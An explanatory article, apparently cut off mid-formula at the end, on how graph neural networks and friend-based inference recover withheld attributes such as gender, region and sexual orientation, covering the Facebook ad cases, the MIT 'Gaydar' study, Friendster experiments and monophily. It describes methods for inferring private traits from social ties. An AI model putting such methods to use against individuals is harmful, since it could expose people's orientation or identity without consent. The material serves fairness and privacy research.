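# How graph-based models recover sensitive attributes from connections and neighbours' features

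## How does a graph model make a prediction, and what does it mean to remove a sensitive attribute?

A graph-based model predicts something about a person from that person's own records and those of the people connected to them. Web companies use the most common kind, the graph neural network (GNN), to recommend news and products, and financial institutions use it to look for fraud in payment networks. Some predictions affect loans, jobs or housing, where US federal law prohibits discrimination. Deleting gender, race or age from the data before training is an obvious precaution, but it often achieves less than one would expect. Friendships, hobbies and neighbours' records can contain much of the same information, so a model that never receives anyone's gender can still treat men and women differently.

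Facebook tried deleting sensitive attributes on a large scale. In March 2018 the National Fair Housing Alliance and other plaintiffs sued the company for letting landlords and estate agents hide housing ads from protected groups. Under the settlement a year later, Facebook changed Lookalike Audiences, a tool that takes an advertiser's list of people and finds other users who resemble them. The version for housing, credit and job ads, called Special Ad Audiences, does not use profile fields such as age, gender, relationship status, religious and political views, school and zip code.

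Sapiezynski, Ghosh and colleagues (2019), in *Algorithms that "Don't See Color"*, measured the effect of the change. They drew lists of 10,000 people from New York voter records, each with a known share of men. They had Facebook build two audiences from each list, one with the old tool and one with the tool without gender, and ran the same ad to both. With a list of only women, the people reached were 96.1% women using the old tool and 91.2% using the tool without gender. With a list of only men, they were over 99% and over 95% men. Facebook's ad delivery adds some skew of its own (a half-male list led to about 70% men with the old tool), but that affects both tools and cannot explain the difference in results between the two lists.

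In June 2022, the U.S. Department of Justice announced in *Justice Department Secures Groundbreaking Settlement Agreement with Meta Platforms* that Meta, Facebook's owner, had agreed to stop using the tool for housing ads by the end of the year. The agreement settled a complaint alleging that the tool's algorithm discriminated by race, sex and other protected characteristics. The department reports that Meta has since stopped using the tool for those ads and built a system to reduce disparities in who sees them. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (Imana, Shen and colleagues, 2025) examines that system from outside the company.

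Facebook described Special Ad Audiences as matching people on "online behavior and activity", which may or may not include friendships. The case therefore shows that deleting sensitive attributes can fail on rich data, but not how much a network adds. Measuring that requires a model with known inputs. In *Addressing Shortcomings in Fair Graph Learning Datasets*, Qian, Mao and colleagues (2024) built one from data on 6,951 Twitter users to predict whether each works in computer science or psychology. The model received a numerical summary of each user's tweets and the list of who follows whom, but not gender. Even so, the share of users assigned to the field coded as positive differed between men and women by 25 percentage points, averaged over five runs. A model given only the tweets produced a difference of 21 points.

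### From a graph to a prediction

In the Twitter example, the graph has a node for each user and an edge for each follow relationship. A node feature is any property of a node that the model takes as input, here the numbers that summarise the user's tweets. The label, written *y*, is what the model tries to predict, and the sensitive attribute, written *s*, is the characteristic on which the prediction should not depend. Two tables hold the whole dataset. The matrix *X* has one row of features per user, and the adjacency matrix *A* has a 1 in the entry for users *i* and *j* if an edge joins them and a 0 otherwise.

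A multilayer perceptron (MLP), the ordinary neural network for tabular data, reads one row of *X* at a time and never sees *A*. This makes it the natural comparison: train an MLP and a GNN on the same features, and the difference between them shows what the graph contributed, as with the 21 and 25 points above. (The comparison is a little rough, since the two models also differ in design.)

A GNN mixes the rows of *X* before it predicts. In each layer, every node's features combine with those of its neighbours, a step known as message passing. For the graph convolutional network (GCN), a particularly popular GNN, Jiang, Han and colleagues (2022), in *FMP*, write the step as

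X′ = ÃX, where Ã = D^(−1/2) (A + I) D^(−1/2).

Adding the identity matrix *I* gives every node an edge to itself, so that a person's own features are included. *D* is a diagonal matrix that holds each node's number of edges, including the self-edge, and multiplying by its inverse square root on both sides keeps people with many connections from dominating the result. For a person *i* with *dᵢ* neighbours, multiplying the features by Ã adds up the person's own features and those of each neighbour *j*, each weighted by 1/√((dᵢ+1)(dⱼ+1)). A full layer also multiplies the features by weights learned in training, which determine how much each feature counts, and usually applies a nonlinear function.

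Suppose Ana knows Ben, Ben knows Cleo, and Ana and Cleo have never met. One feature records whether a person plays chess, and only Cleo does, so its values are 0 for Ana, 0 for Ben and 1 for Cleo. After one layer, the values are 0, 0.41 and 0.50. Ben's value has risen because he is connected to Cleo. After a second layer, Ana's value rises to 0.17, because she receives from Ben part of what he received from Cleo. Two layers therefore bring in information from friends of friends, and Dai and Wang (2021) note in *Say No to the Discrimination* that *k* layers capture the network up to *k* steps away. The numbers a node holds after the last layer are its representation, which the model uses to predict the label. If friends tend to share a gender or a home region, this mixing affects what the representation contains.

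### What deletion removes

Leaving the sensitive attribute out of the input is called fairness through unawareness. In tabular data, this guarantees only that two people whose remaining records are identical get the same prediction. Predictions can still differ between groups, because the remaining records may differ systematically between them. A feature or connection pattern that is statistically related to the sensitive attribute is a proxy for it. When labels differ between groups in the training data, a model trained only for accuracy can improve its predictions by using proxies.

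Weak proxies can reveal a sensitive attribute when a model combines many of them. If a population has equal numbers of men and women, and 60% of women and 40% of men list a certain hobby, guessing gender from that hobby is right 60% of the time. With eleven such hobbies, independent of one another within each gender, a majority vote is right about 75% of the time, and with 101 it is right about 98% of the time. Real features overlap, so accuracy rises more slowly, but large systems can use hundreds or thousands of them.

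In August 2019 the US Department of Housing and Urban Development proposed a rule on disparate impact, the legal doctrine under which a neutral-looking practice can count as discrimination if it harms a protected group. A defendant could have answered such a claim by showing that a model's inputs did not rely materially on "substitutes or close proxies" for protected classes and that the model predicted something legitimate, such as credit risk. Sapiezynski and colleagues called this approach flawed, based on their Facebook results. The proposed test excluded close proxies as well as the protected attributes themselves, but an inspector who checked the eleven hobbies one at a time would find no close proxy among them.

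Deleting a sensitive attribute does even less on a graph than in a table. Removing the gender column from *X* leaves the other features and *A* unchanged, so the prediction for a woman can still depend on her friends' hobbies and the pattern of ties around her. Even the modest guarantee from the table is weaker, because two people with identical records can now get different predictions if they have different friends.

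"Removed" can also mean two different things. A company may delete the attribute for everybody, which leaves only proxies. Or one person may withhold it while their friends disclose theirs, so a model can use the friends' stated genders or ages as evidence.

### Measuring unequal predictions

Researchers mostly report two numbers. Writing ŷ = 1 for a positive prediction, such as an approved loan, and *s* = 0 or 1 for the two groups, the parity gap is

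ΔSP = |P(ŷ = 1 | s = 0) − P(ŷ = 1 | s = 1)|,

the difference between the shares of each group that get the positive prediction. The opportunity gap makes the same comparison only among people whose true label is positive:

ΔEO = |P(ŷ = 1 | y = 1, s = 0) − P(ŷ = 1 | y = 1, s = 1)|.

Imagine a lender with 200 applicants.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Would repay | 60 | 40 |
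| Approved, would repay | 54 | 30 |
| Approved, would not repay | 6 | 6 |
| Approved in total | 60 | 36 |

The parity gap is 60% − 36% = 24 points. Among those who would repay, the lender approves 54 of 60 men (90%) and 30 of 40 women (75%), so the opportunity gap is 15 points. A lender with perfect foresight would approve exactly the 60 men and 40 women who would repay, reducing the opportunity gap to zero but leaving a parity gap of 20 points. Conversely, if the lender approved 50 people of each gender, including all 40 creditworthy women but only 45 of the 60 creditworthy men, the parity gap would be zero and the opportunity gap would be 25 points. Both measures take absolute values, so neither shows which group fared worse.

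A gap in outcomes is also a different thing from a leak. Three questions come up whenever someone deletes an attribute, and it is easy to answer one with evidence about another:

- Can anyone recover the attribute from what remains?
- Does the model use it?
- Do outcomes differ between the groups?

A sensitive attribute can be recovered, or leaks, if a classifier can predict it better than chance from data or representations that do not contain it. Researchers often test a model's representations for leakage by training a separate classifier, called a probe, to predict the attribute from them. Whether the model uses the attribute is harder to establish, because that depends on what it would have predicted if the information about the attribute had been different. The two gaps measure only outcomes, so they do not by themselves show whether the model recovered or used the attribute.

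None of these answers determines the others. A friendship network may reveal people's home region almost perfectly while a model trained on an unrelated task ignores it. A lender might deliberately use gender to equalise approval rates, so its model would rely heavily on gender but have a parity gap of zero. In the Twitter data, the labels themselves differ by gender. By the counts Qian and colleagues list, 49% of one gender and 16% of the other are in the positive field. A flawless classifier would have a parity gap of about 34 points, more than the GCN's 25, so the GCN's gap could arise even if the model only detects who tweets about computing. The opportunity gap, 16 points for the GCN and 13 for the MLP, is more troubling because flawless predictions would remove it, but we still can't tell from it which input is responsible.

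### Homophily and the recurring datasets

Much of the argument about graphs turns on how often edges join people of the same group. Sensitive homophily is the share of edges that do so. On its own the figure can mislead, because some same-group edges would arise even if people made friends with no regard to group. If one group makes up a share *c* of the population, two people drawn at random both belong to it with probability c², and both belong to the other group with probability (1−c)². The level to expect by chance is therefore c² + (1−c)². With two equal groups that is 50%; with a group that makes up 90% of the population it is already 82%. (The formula assumes that members of both groups have about the same number of ties.)

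Six datasets recur in this research. Dai and Wang assembled three from real social ties:

- Pokec-z holds 67,797 users of a Slovak social network, with their region as the sensitive attribute and their field of work as the label.
- Pokec-n holds 66,569 users of the same network from another province, with the same attribute and label.
- NBA links 403 basketball players through their Twitter relationships; the sensitive attribute is whether a player comes from the US or overseas, and the label is whether his salary exceeds the median.

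The other three come from Agarwal, Lakkaraju and Zitnik (2021), in *Towards a Unified Framework for Fair and Stable Graph Representation Learning*, who turned ordinary tables into graphs by joining records that resemble each other:

- German covers 1,000 bank clients, with gender as the sensitive attribute and good or bad credit risk as the label.
- Bail, also called Recidivism, covers 18,876 defendants whom US state courts released on bail, with race as the sensitive attribute and a bail decision as the label.
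- Credit covers 30,000 credit-card users, with age as the sensitive attribute and default on payment as the label.

The table below shows each graph's level of homophily, calculated from edge and group counts in Dai and Wang for the first three graphs and in Qian and colleagues for the rest. The last column places each graph on a scale from 0 (chance) to 1 (complete separation of the groups).

| Dataset | Same-group edges | Expected by chance | Position between chance and separation |
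|---|---|---|---|
| Pokec-z | 95.5% | 54% | 0.90 |
| Pokec-n | 95.7% | 59% | 0.89 |
| NBA | 73.4% | 61% | 0.32 |
| German | 80% | 57% | 0.54 |
| Bail | 52% | 50% | 0.04 |
| Credit | 96% | 84% | 0.74 |

Jiang and colleagues, using somewhat larger edge lists for the first three, report figures within about a point of these. Credit and Pokec-n have similar raw percentages, but most of Credit's 96% comes from one age group making up 91% of its people. NBA and Credit are both about 12 points above chance, but Credit's chance level is much closer to 100%. In Bail, edges connect people of different races nearly as often as random pairing would, so one neighbour's race is almost useless for guessing a defendant's own. In the two Pokec networks, one friend's region is usually enough to guess a user's own.

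## How do a person's friends reveal an attribute the person has withheld?

Most attributes divide friendships less sharply than region does in the Pokec networks, but people tend to have many friends, and weak evidence from each can add up. If Ana hides her gender on a social network and most of her friends state theirs, anyone who can see her friend list can guess that she shares the majority's gender. The guess depends on what her friends disclose, so it fails if a company has deleted everybody's gender.

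### Why friends resemble each other

Altenburger and Ugander (2017), in *Bias and variance in the social structure of gender*, distinguish choice homophily from induced homophily. Choice homophily comes from preference, as when some women would rather be friends with women. Induced homophily comes from opportunity. A pupil at a girls' school makes mostly female friends whatever she prefers, because she mostly meets girls. Most networks contain both kinds, though for an attribute like region, opportunity probably accounts for most of the homophily.

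Both leak, because the guess about Ana relies only on connected people matching more often than chance would predict. The reason they match doesn't change the calculation, but it does affect who is exposed. Someone who doesn't care where their friends come from will still mostly befriend people who live nearby, and so will reveal their home region.

### Counting friends

The simplest method is a majority vote among direct friends. In the version Altenburger and Ugander tested, a person's score for a group is the fraction of their friends with a known attribute who belong to that group. If no friend has disclosed the attribute, the score is the group's share among everyone who has.

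That fallback matters when few people disclose the attribute. Dai and Wang assumed that only 200 of the 67,797 users in Pokec-z had revealed their region. The average user there has 26 friends, so fewer than one user in twelve would have a friend among the 200. One solution is to use information from beyond a person's immediate friends. A method known as ZGL models a random walk through the network and compares the chances of reaching a known member of each group first. In effect, it repeats the majority vote, using guesses about some people as evidence about others. Dai and Wang instead trained a GCN on the 200 known users to estimate the region of everyone else.

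A majority vote gives a guess but no reliable measure of confidence. Bayes' rule supplies one under simple assumptions. Suppose groups A and B are equally large, and each of a person's friends belongs to the person's own group with probability *h*, independently of the other friends. If the person is in A, the probability of having *a* friends in A and *b* in B is proportional to hᵃ(1−h)ᵇ. If the person is in B, it is proportional to (1−h)ᵃhᵇ. The odds that the person is in A are the ratio of the two:

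odds = (h / (1−h))^(a−b).

With four friends in A and one in B, the exponent is 3. At h = 0.8 the odds are 4³, or 64 to 1, a probability of 98.5%. At h = 0.55 they are about 1.8 to 1, or 65%. The odds depend only on the difference between the two counts, so 53 friends in A and 50 in B give the same odds as four and one.

| Homophily *h* | Lead of 1 friend | Lead of 3 | Lead of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
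| 0.55 | 55% | 65% | 88% |
| 0.65 | 65% | 86% | 99.8% |
| 0.80 | 80% | 98.5% | over 99.99% |
| 0.95 | 95% | 99.99% | over 99.99% |

At h = 0.5, the odds stay even however many friends a person has. Below 0.5, as in a network of mostly heterosexual couples, ties still reveal the attribute, because each one is evidence that the two people belong to opposite groups.

The percentages on the right of the table are too high because people often make several friends at once. Suppose Ana's four friends in group A are all members of one team, and people in A are four times as likely as people in B to join it. She met all four by joining the team, so together they multiply the odds that she is in A by only 4. The formula counts them as four separate pieces of evidence and multiplies the odds by 4⁴ = 256. Ana's fifth friend, who is in B and whom she met elsewhere, divides the odds by 4. The correct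 probability that Ana is in A is therefore 50%, but the formula gives 98.5%.

That is an extreme case, but even mild dependence greatly reduces the information that a large number of friends provides. A standard result from survey statistics is that *n* observations with a correlation of ρ between each pair carry roughly as much information as n/(1+(n−1)ρ) independent ones. With ρ = 0.05, a hundred friends provide about as much information as 17 independent ones, and no number of friends provides more than 20 would. At h = 0.55, someone with 55 friends in one group and 45 in the other would seem to have an 88% probability of belonging to the first. Allowing for the correlation lowers that to about 58%.

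There is good evidence that ties depart from independence in this way. Altenburger and Ugander counted each student's same-gender friends in early Facebook data from 97 US colleges. In every network, the counts varied more from student to student than they would if ties were independent.

Disclosure isn't random either. People who hide an attribute may have different friends from people who state it, and friends who state theirs may not be representative of those who don't. An analyst can account for correlated ties by fitting a classifier to people whose attribute is known, instead of multiplying odds. But to check whether people who hide the attribute have unusual friendships, the analyst would need to know what they are hiding.

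### How much one friend reveals in measured networks

The groups in the Pokec and NBA datasets differ in size, so a friend from the smaller group provides a different amount of information than a friend from the larger one. *H* is the share of ties that connect members of the same group, and *m* is the smaller group's share of the population. If members of both groups have the same number of friends on average, a person whose only known friend is in the smaller group has a probability of 1 − (1−H)/(2m) of being in it too. The last column below applies this formula to the homophily figures from Jiang and colleagues and the group sizes in Dai and Wang.

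| Dataset | Same-group ties | Smaller group's share | Probability of being in the smaller group, given one friend who is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pokec-n | 95.30% | 29% | 92% |
| Pokec-z | 95.06% | 35% | 93% |
| NBA | 72.37% | 27% | 48% |

In the Pokec networks, knowing a single friend's attribute makes an otherwise unlikely guess nearly certain. In the NBA network, one overseas friend nearly doubles the probability that a player is from overseas, but he is still slightly more likely to be American. A second overseas friend would raise the probability that he is from overseas to about 70% if the ties were independent.

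The Pokec figures are a poor guide to how well friends reveal gender or race, though, because they are for region, and geography limits whom people meet far more than gender does. Across the 97 colleges, Altenburger and Ugander found that the share of same-gender friendships was close to what the mix of men and women would produce by chance. Homophily can be statistically significant in such data and still be nearly useless for prediction. With hundreds of thousands of ties, a researcher can be sure that 52% of them join people of the same gender when chance would give 50%, but knowing one friend's gender then improves the accuracy of a guess by only two percentage points. In a representative college network, majority voting among direct friends predicted gender poorly, but friends of friends were more informative.

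### The MIT Facebook study

Sexual orientation is more sensitive than region, and researchers have far fewer chances to study it. *What demographic attributes do our digital footprints reveal?* (2018), a systematic review, found only seven studies that inferred it from digital traces. The best known began in 2007 as a class project by two students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), Carter Jernigan and Behram Mistree. Their paper, *Gaydar*, appeared in First Monday's *Volume 14, Number 10* (2009).

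Jernigan and Mistree downloaded 4,080 Facebook profiles from the MIT network, which they could see because they belonged to it. They used each person's gender, list of friends and "interested in" field, which they took to indicate sexual orientation. The training data came from the profiles of 1,544 straight men, 21 bisexual men and 33 gay men, according to a press account that the blog Madisonian quoted in *Using data from the social network Facebook* (2009).

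The classifier used logistic regression, a standard method that turns a measurement into a probability. The main measurement was the percentage of a person's friends who identified as gay men. The method learns how much weight to give that percentage from people whose orientation is already known, so it does not assume that each friend is an independent piece of evidence.

Gay men's percentage of gay male friends was between 3 and 18.3 times that of straight men, according to *‘Too much information’* (Marcus, 2009), a news report on the study. FlowingData, a statistics blog, puts the average ratio at around seven and reports that, in the test data, the classifier labelled 17% of gay men as straight and 22% of straight men as gay.

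Even with those error rates, the label would be very unreliable, because so few of the men were gay. Among the 33 gay and 1,544 straight men in the sample, the classifier would correctly flag about 27 gay men and wrongly flag about 340 straight ones. Only about 7% of the men it labelled gay would be gay. That is still more than three times the 2% expected from picking men at random, so the friend lists clearly reveal some information about sexual orientation. A stricter cutoff would flag fewer straight men but miss more gay ones.

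The students then ran the program on 947 men who had not stated their orientation. They had no rigorous way to check the results, but they privately knew of ten men in the network who were gay and hadn't said so on Facebook. The program labelled all ten as gay. This is weak evidence because the test included no straight men, so a program that labelled every man gay would also have passed. Men whom the students knew to be gay may also have had more openly gay friends than men who had told nobody.

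The method worked less well for lesbians and for bisexual men and women. For bisexual men, one likely reason is that the program had only 21 examples to learn from. The friendships of women and bisexual people may also be less divided by orientation, but the reported results aren't enough to tell these explanations apart.

Kevin Bankston of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told Marcus that the study was a good reason for people to hide their friend lists. But hiding a list from strangers would not have stopped the two students, who had access as fellow members of the MIT network. It also does not stop the platform, which holds every list.

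### When other people disclose, or join

Ana's privacy also depends on whether her friends state their gender, which she doesn't control. Suppose she has 20 friends, each with a 65% chance of sharing her gender (h = 0.65). If ten of them state their gender, hers typically leads by three, and the formula gives it a probability of 86%. If all 20 do, the typical lead is six and the probability rises to 98%. Correlated friendships would lower both probabilities, but her gender would still become easier to guess as more friends stated theirs.

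Sarigol, Garcia and Schweitzer (2014) measured this effect on Friendster, a social network that preceded Facebook, in *Online Privacy as a Collective Phenomenon*. Their data came from public pages saved by the Internet Archive and covered 3.4 million profiles and 11 million friendships. They sorted people into eight classes by gender and by whether they said they were looking to date men, women or both. In a random sample of the network, about 30% of friendships joined people of the same class, compared with about 21% expected by chance given the class sizes, so these friendships are much more mixed than those in Pokec.

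In their first experiment, they took about a million users who had stated a romantic interest, hid the profiles of some, and trained a classifier to recover the hidden classes from the rest. The classifier used counts of each class among a person's friends, friends of friends, and people one step further out. They repeated this, varying the share of users who disclosed their interest, and scored the results with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for guesses no better than chance and 1 for perfect ones.

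Predictions improved as more people disclosed their orientation, but more for some groups than others. On the fitted trend, raising the share who disclose from 10% to 90% would add about 0.19 to kappa for gay men, but under 0.02 for straight men. Gay men who keep their orientation private therefore lose the most privacy when other users become more open. When the classifier predicted that someone was a lesbian, it was right up to 60% of the time, but it identified only 2% to 4% of lesbians. The leak can still be dangerous for those few.

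The second experiment asked about people with no account at all. A platform can learn that such people exist, and whom they know, when its members upload their phone or email contacts. Friendster numbered its users in the order they joined, so Sarigol and colleagues could treat later arrivals as non-users at an earlier date. They proceeded in three steps:

1. Train a classifier on the people who had already joined, using only information about their friends.
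2. Assume that 50%, 70% or 90% of members share their contacts, and keep only those members' ties to non-users.
3. Predict each non-user's gender and orientation class from the ties that remain.

Accuracy rose as the network grew. On the fitted trend, kappa increased by 0.12 to 0.16 as membership rose from none to all of the eventual users, with the largest increase at the highest rate of contact sharing. With 60% of users inside the network and 90% of them sharing contacts, the classifier correctly classified 52% of the non-users who had at least one friend inside. Straight men made up 47% of the users with a known orientation, so labelling every non-user a straight man would do nearly as well if the non-users had a similar mix.

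The leak is easier to see in the smaller groups. Gay men were about 4% of these users. The classifier identified 9% of gay non-users when about a tenth of their known friends were gay men, and this rate rose clearly once the share of gay friends passed a fifth. For lesbians, the classifier did not improve significantly as the network grew.

Garcia returned to Friendster in a 2017 paper, summarised in his lecture slides *Complex Privacy in Online Social Networks*. This audit also started from the site's first 20 million users, about 3 million of whom had public information. It predicted non-users' gender, marital status and romantic interests directly from those of their friends. The predictions improved with the size of the network, with members' tendency to disclose, and with the product of the two. The product matters because a new member exposes outsiders mainly by sharing contacts, and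 a shared contact list is more useful to a platform that already has information about many of the people on it.

"You are not in full control of your privacy," Garcia told Science News in *On social media, privacy is no longer a personal choice*, but noted that the result does not show that any company builds such profiles. The Friendster experiments are also limited because all the "non-users" eventually joined. People who never join social networks may have fewer friends on them, or friends who share less.

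Location is easier to infer from friends than orientation, as one would expect from the Pokec figures. In *Collective aspects of privacy in the Twitter social network* (2018), Garcia, Goel and colleagues studied 1,017 Twitter users and the 68,447 people they exchanged replies with. They predicted where each of the 1,017 lived using only friends who had joined earlier and had posted from Twitter's mobile app, which they took as a sign that those friends had shared their contacts. The predictions were far better than a random baseline, and the errors were smaller for users with more such friends.

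A social network can also infer relationships between people who haven't joined it. In *One Plus One Makes Three (for Social Networks)*, Horvát, Hanselmann and colleagues (2012) trained a model to predict whether two non-members who both know the same member also know each other. The model used confirmed contacts between members and members' email contacts with non-members. It recovered a substantial proportion of the relationships between non-members, although neither person had given the platform any information.

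## Can connections reveal an attribute when friends are no more alike than strangers?

Taking a vote among a person's friends predicts region well but gender badly. In the Pokec samples, nearly all ties join people from the same region. *New Benchmarks for Learning on Non-Homophilous Graphs* (Lim, Li and colleagues, 2021) found that only 44.5% of ties across the whole network join people of the same gender. Stanford News (2018) reported that gender had been easier to hide online than age, race or political views, which friends tend to share. But a person's friends of friends can reveal their gender even when their friends cannot, because some people have mostly female friends and others have mostly male ones.

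### A network without homophily that still leaks

Suppose half of all people choose women for 90% of their friends, and the other half choose women for 10%, regardless of their own gender. On average, half of women's friends and half of men's friends are women, so friends share a gender exactly as often as they would by chance.

Now take two friends of the same person. If that person prefers women, both friends are women with probability 0.9² = 0.81, and both are men with probability 0.1² = 0.01. If the person prefers men, the two figures swap. Either way, the two friends share a gender 82% of the time. (Friendship is mutual, but these numbers still hold if the chance of a tie is proportional to the product of the two people's preferences for each other's gender.)

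Suppose Ana hides her gender and Ben is her friend. If nearly all of Ben's other friends are women, he probably belongs to the half who prefer female friends, and the odds that Ana is a woman are about 9 to 1. Ben's own gender doesn't help predict hers. A second friend with the same preference raises the odds to 81 to 1, while a friend who prefers male friends cancels out one who prefers female friends. The guess would be the same if all of Ana's friends hid their own gender, as long as enough of their other friends stated theirs.

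Counting the women among Ana's friends reveals only how strongly she prefers female friends, which is unrelated to her own gender. Altenburger and Ugander contrast "the company you keep" with "the company you're kept in". The underlying pattern, which they call monophily ("love of one"), is unusually large variation in how strongly individuals prefer friends of one group, whatever their own group.

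### Separating the average preference from the variation

In their model, each person *i* in group *r* has a preference hᵢ, the expected share of that person's friends who belong to the same group. Homophily concerns the average of these preferences, hᵣ, and monophily concerns their spread:

Var(hᵢ) = φᵣ hᵣ(1 − hᵣ).

At φ = 0 everyone in the group has the same preference, and at φ = 1 each person has friends from only one group. In the 90/10 example, the average preference h is 0.5 and the variance is 0.16, so φ = 0.16/0.25 = 0.64. The probability that two friends of the same person match is h² + (1−h)² + 2φh(1−h), which again gives 82% in this example.

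The average is easy to estimate: divide the group's same-group ties by all its ties. The spread is harder, because friend counts would vary somewhat even if everyone had the same preference. For a person with *d* friends, the model predicts that the number from the same group has variance

d h(1−h) [1 + (d−1)φ].

The part before the square brackets is what coin tosses would produce. The part inside them is the correction for correlated friends in a majority vote, with φ in place of ρ.

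Altenburger and Ugander first assume that φ is zero. For each person, they square the difference between the actual and expected counts and divide it by the coin-toss variance, then add up the results. Without monophily, the total should be close to the number of people in the group. If it is much larger, they use the excess to estimate φ, use that estimate to give people with many friends less weight, and re-estimate the average. They repeat these steps until the weighted total is close to the number of people.

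The Amherst College data include 1,015 women and 1,017 men. 55% of women's ties were with women, and 51% of men's were with men. The monophily index was 0.04 for both, which means students' preferences typically differed from the average by about 10 percentage points, compared with 40 in the invented example.

With balanced groups and an index of φ = 0.04, two friends of the same student share a gender only 52% of the time, so one friend of a friend is nearly useless as evidence of a student's gender. But students in these college networks had about 75 friends on average, so someone like Ana has more than 5,000 two-step paths to other students.

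Under the model, women make up an average of 52% of a woman's friends' other friends and 48% of a man's. If a person's friends have independent preferences, guessing the person's gender from whether this share is above or below 50% is right about 93% of the time.

Combining many direct friends does not strengthen the weak signal from homophily in the same way. If 52% of ties joined people of the same gender and preferences varied as much as at Amherst, a vote among 75 direct friends would be right only about 57% of the time. Ana's own preference affects all 75 ties, so having more friends doesn't average it out. Looking two steps away replaces her preference with those of 75 different people.

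The 93% is still too optimistic for a real college. Ana's friends may belong to the same team or live in the same dormitory, and then their preferences are not independent.

### Gender in college networks

Altenburger and Ugander tested this idea on the 97 Facebook networks from September 2005. They left out three women's colleges and all students without a stated gender, then hid the gender of randomly chosen students and tried to recover it.

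They compared the vote among direct friends with two methods that use friends of friends. In a two-hop majority vote, everyone two steps away from Ana votes, and someone she can reach through three friends gets three votes. The other method, LINK, which Elena Zheleva and Lise Getoor introduced in 2009, fits a logistic regression to the rows of the adjacency matrix. Each person in the network becomes a yes-or-no feature ("is Ana a friend of Ben?") with its own weight, and Ana's score is the sum of her friends' weights.

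LINK appears to use only direct friends, but the weights depend on people two steps away. In a simplified version with equally large groups, the weight of a friend with *F* known female friends and *M* known male ones is about

log[(F + 1)/(M + 1)].

A friend with 59 female and 19 male friends therefore multiplies the odds that Ana is a woman by 60/20 = 3, whatever the friend's own gender.

The researchers measured success by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen woman gets a higher "female" score than a randomly chosen man, where 0.5 is chance. LINK did best at Amherst. Across the colleges, the two-hop vote considerably outperformed the one-hop vote. The one-hop vote did better at colleges with more homophily and the two-hop vote at colleges with more monophily, as one would expect if they rely on different patterns.

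LINK's weights also suggest that homophily was not responsible. If it were, female friends' weights would mostly point towards "woman" and male friends' weights towards "man". At Amherst, the weights of men and women overlapped almost completely, according to the supplement to the published paper, *Monophily in social networks introduces similarity among friends-of-friends* (Altenburger and Ugander, 2018).

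Lim and colleagues tested similar methods on three social networks: Penn94, a network of 41,554 students from the same Facebook collection; the full Pokec network, with 1.6 million users; and a European network of 28,281 users of the music service Deezer. They spread known genders along single ties or two-step paths, which is close to the one-hop and two-hop votes. The table gives the percentage of people whose gender each method predicted correctly.

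| Network | Excess homophily | One hop | Two hops | LINK | Own features only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penn94 | 0.05 | 63.2% | 74.1% | 80.8% | 73.6% |
| Pokec | 0.00 | 53.1% | 76.8% | 80.5% | 62.4% |
| Deezer | 0.03 | 56.5% | 57.0% | 57.7% | 66.6% |

Excess homophily is the sum of one figure for each gender. That figure is the share of the group's ties that stay within the group minus the group's share of the population, or zero if the result is negative. The sum runs from 0 to 1.

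On Pokec, the homophily measure is zero to three decimal places, yet LINK predicts gender correctly for four users in five. It also does much better than a multilayer perceptron given each user's own profile features, such as age and region. Monophily may not explain the whole gap between one-hop and two-hop methods, though. Slightly more than half of Pokec's ties join a man and a woman, and one-hop propagation cannot exploit this because it treats friends as alike.

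Deezer is a counterexample, because the second hop adds almost nothing there. One likely reason is that its users average fewer than seven ties. In the Amherst calculation, reducing friends from 75 to seven lowers expected accuracy from 93% to roughly 60%, with no change in anyone's preferences. The artists Deezer users like reveal more about their gender than their connections do.

The choice of metric can also hide how much connections reveal. At MIT, the two-hop vote ranked students by gender better than the one-hop vote, but assigned fewer of them to the right gender when Altenburger and Ugander used the college's gender ratio as the cutoff. A slightly lower cutoff would have reduced the errors. An auditor who looked only at accuracy at the original cutoff would have concluded that friends of friends reveal less about gender than friends do.

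### Switching homophily and monophily on and off

Real networks contain many patterns at once, so a correlation between monophily and accuracy does not prove that one causes the other. Altenburger and Ugander therefore generated artificial networks in which they controlled both homophily and monophily.

The stochastic block model is the standard tool for this. It connects two people with probability p_in if they belong to the same group and p_out if they don't. If p_in is larger, the network has homophily. Everyone in a group has the same preferences, so there is no monophily.

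Their overdispersed version draws each person's probabilities at random from a distribution whose mean is p_in or p_out. These probabilities determine the person's expected number of friends in each group. The model joins two people with a probability proportional to the product of their expected counts. A separate parameter controls how much these probabilities vary between people, so the researchers could change monophily without changing homophily.

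| | No monophily | Monophily |
|---|---|---|
| **No homophily** | Ties carry no information about the group | One-hop methods fail; the two-hop vote and LINK work well |
| **Homophily** | All the methods work well | Both patterns are available |

In the top right cell, friends were no more alike than strangers, and the one-hop methods had no predictive power, but the methods that used friends of friends performed very well. When the researchers increased the spread and held everything else fixed, the two-hop vote improved relative to the one-hop vote. Homophily is therefore sufficient but not necessary for inferring an attribute. In Scientific American's *Friends of Friends Can Reveal Hidden Information about a Person*, Ugander said that researchers had previously assumed LINK worked only if friends were similar.

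The artificial networks show that monophily can cause a leak on its own, but some networks may have too little of it. Altenburger and Ugander found no statistically significant monophily in a communication network of 74 people around the terrorist Noordin Top. A network of political blogs had a great deal of both homophily and monophily. About 90% of ties joined blogs on the same side, and the monophily index was around 0.2 because some liberal blogs linked mostly to conservative ones and vice versa.

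### When a survey limits who people can name

The Add Health study asked pupils at US schools to name their friends, but let each pupil name at most five boys and five girls. This limit can reduce the gender homophily recorded in the data. A girl with eight close female friends can name only five of them, so her list may look more balanced by gender than her actual friendships are.

However, the limit applies only to the names a pupil gives, so any number of girls can name the same boy. If nearly everyone who names Ben is a girl, Ana naming him suggests that she is one too. LINK could still predict gender with high accuracy by using who named whom, and Altenburger and Ugander concluded that capping the number of friends in a survey cannot guarantee privacy.

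Ignoring who had named whom changed the result. In the undirected version of the school network examined most closely, the one-hop vote beat the two-hop vote, the reverse of the college result. Combining the capped lists with the uncapped ones probably obscured the variation that the two-hop vote needs.

### Position in the network

People can also resemble each other in how they are connected, without having any friends in common. For example, young people may have more contacts than old people. Suppose under-25s are 30% of a network's users but 60% of those with about 300 contacts. Learning that Ana has about 300 contacts then doubles the probability that she is under 25, whoever those contacts are.

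Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling Privacy Vulnerabilities*, proposed a measure that covers both this case and ordinary homophily. Their Generalized Homophily Ratio for person *i* is

P(sᵢ = sⱼ | δ(i, j, r) = 1),

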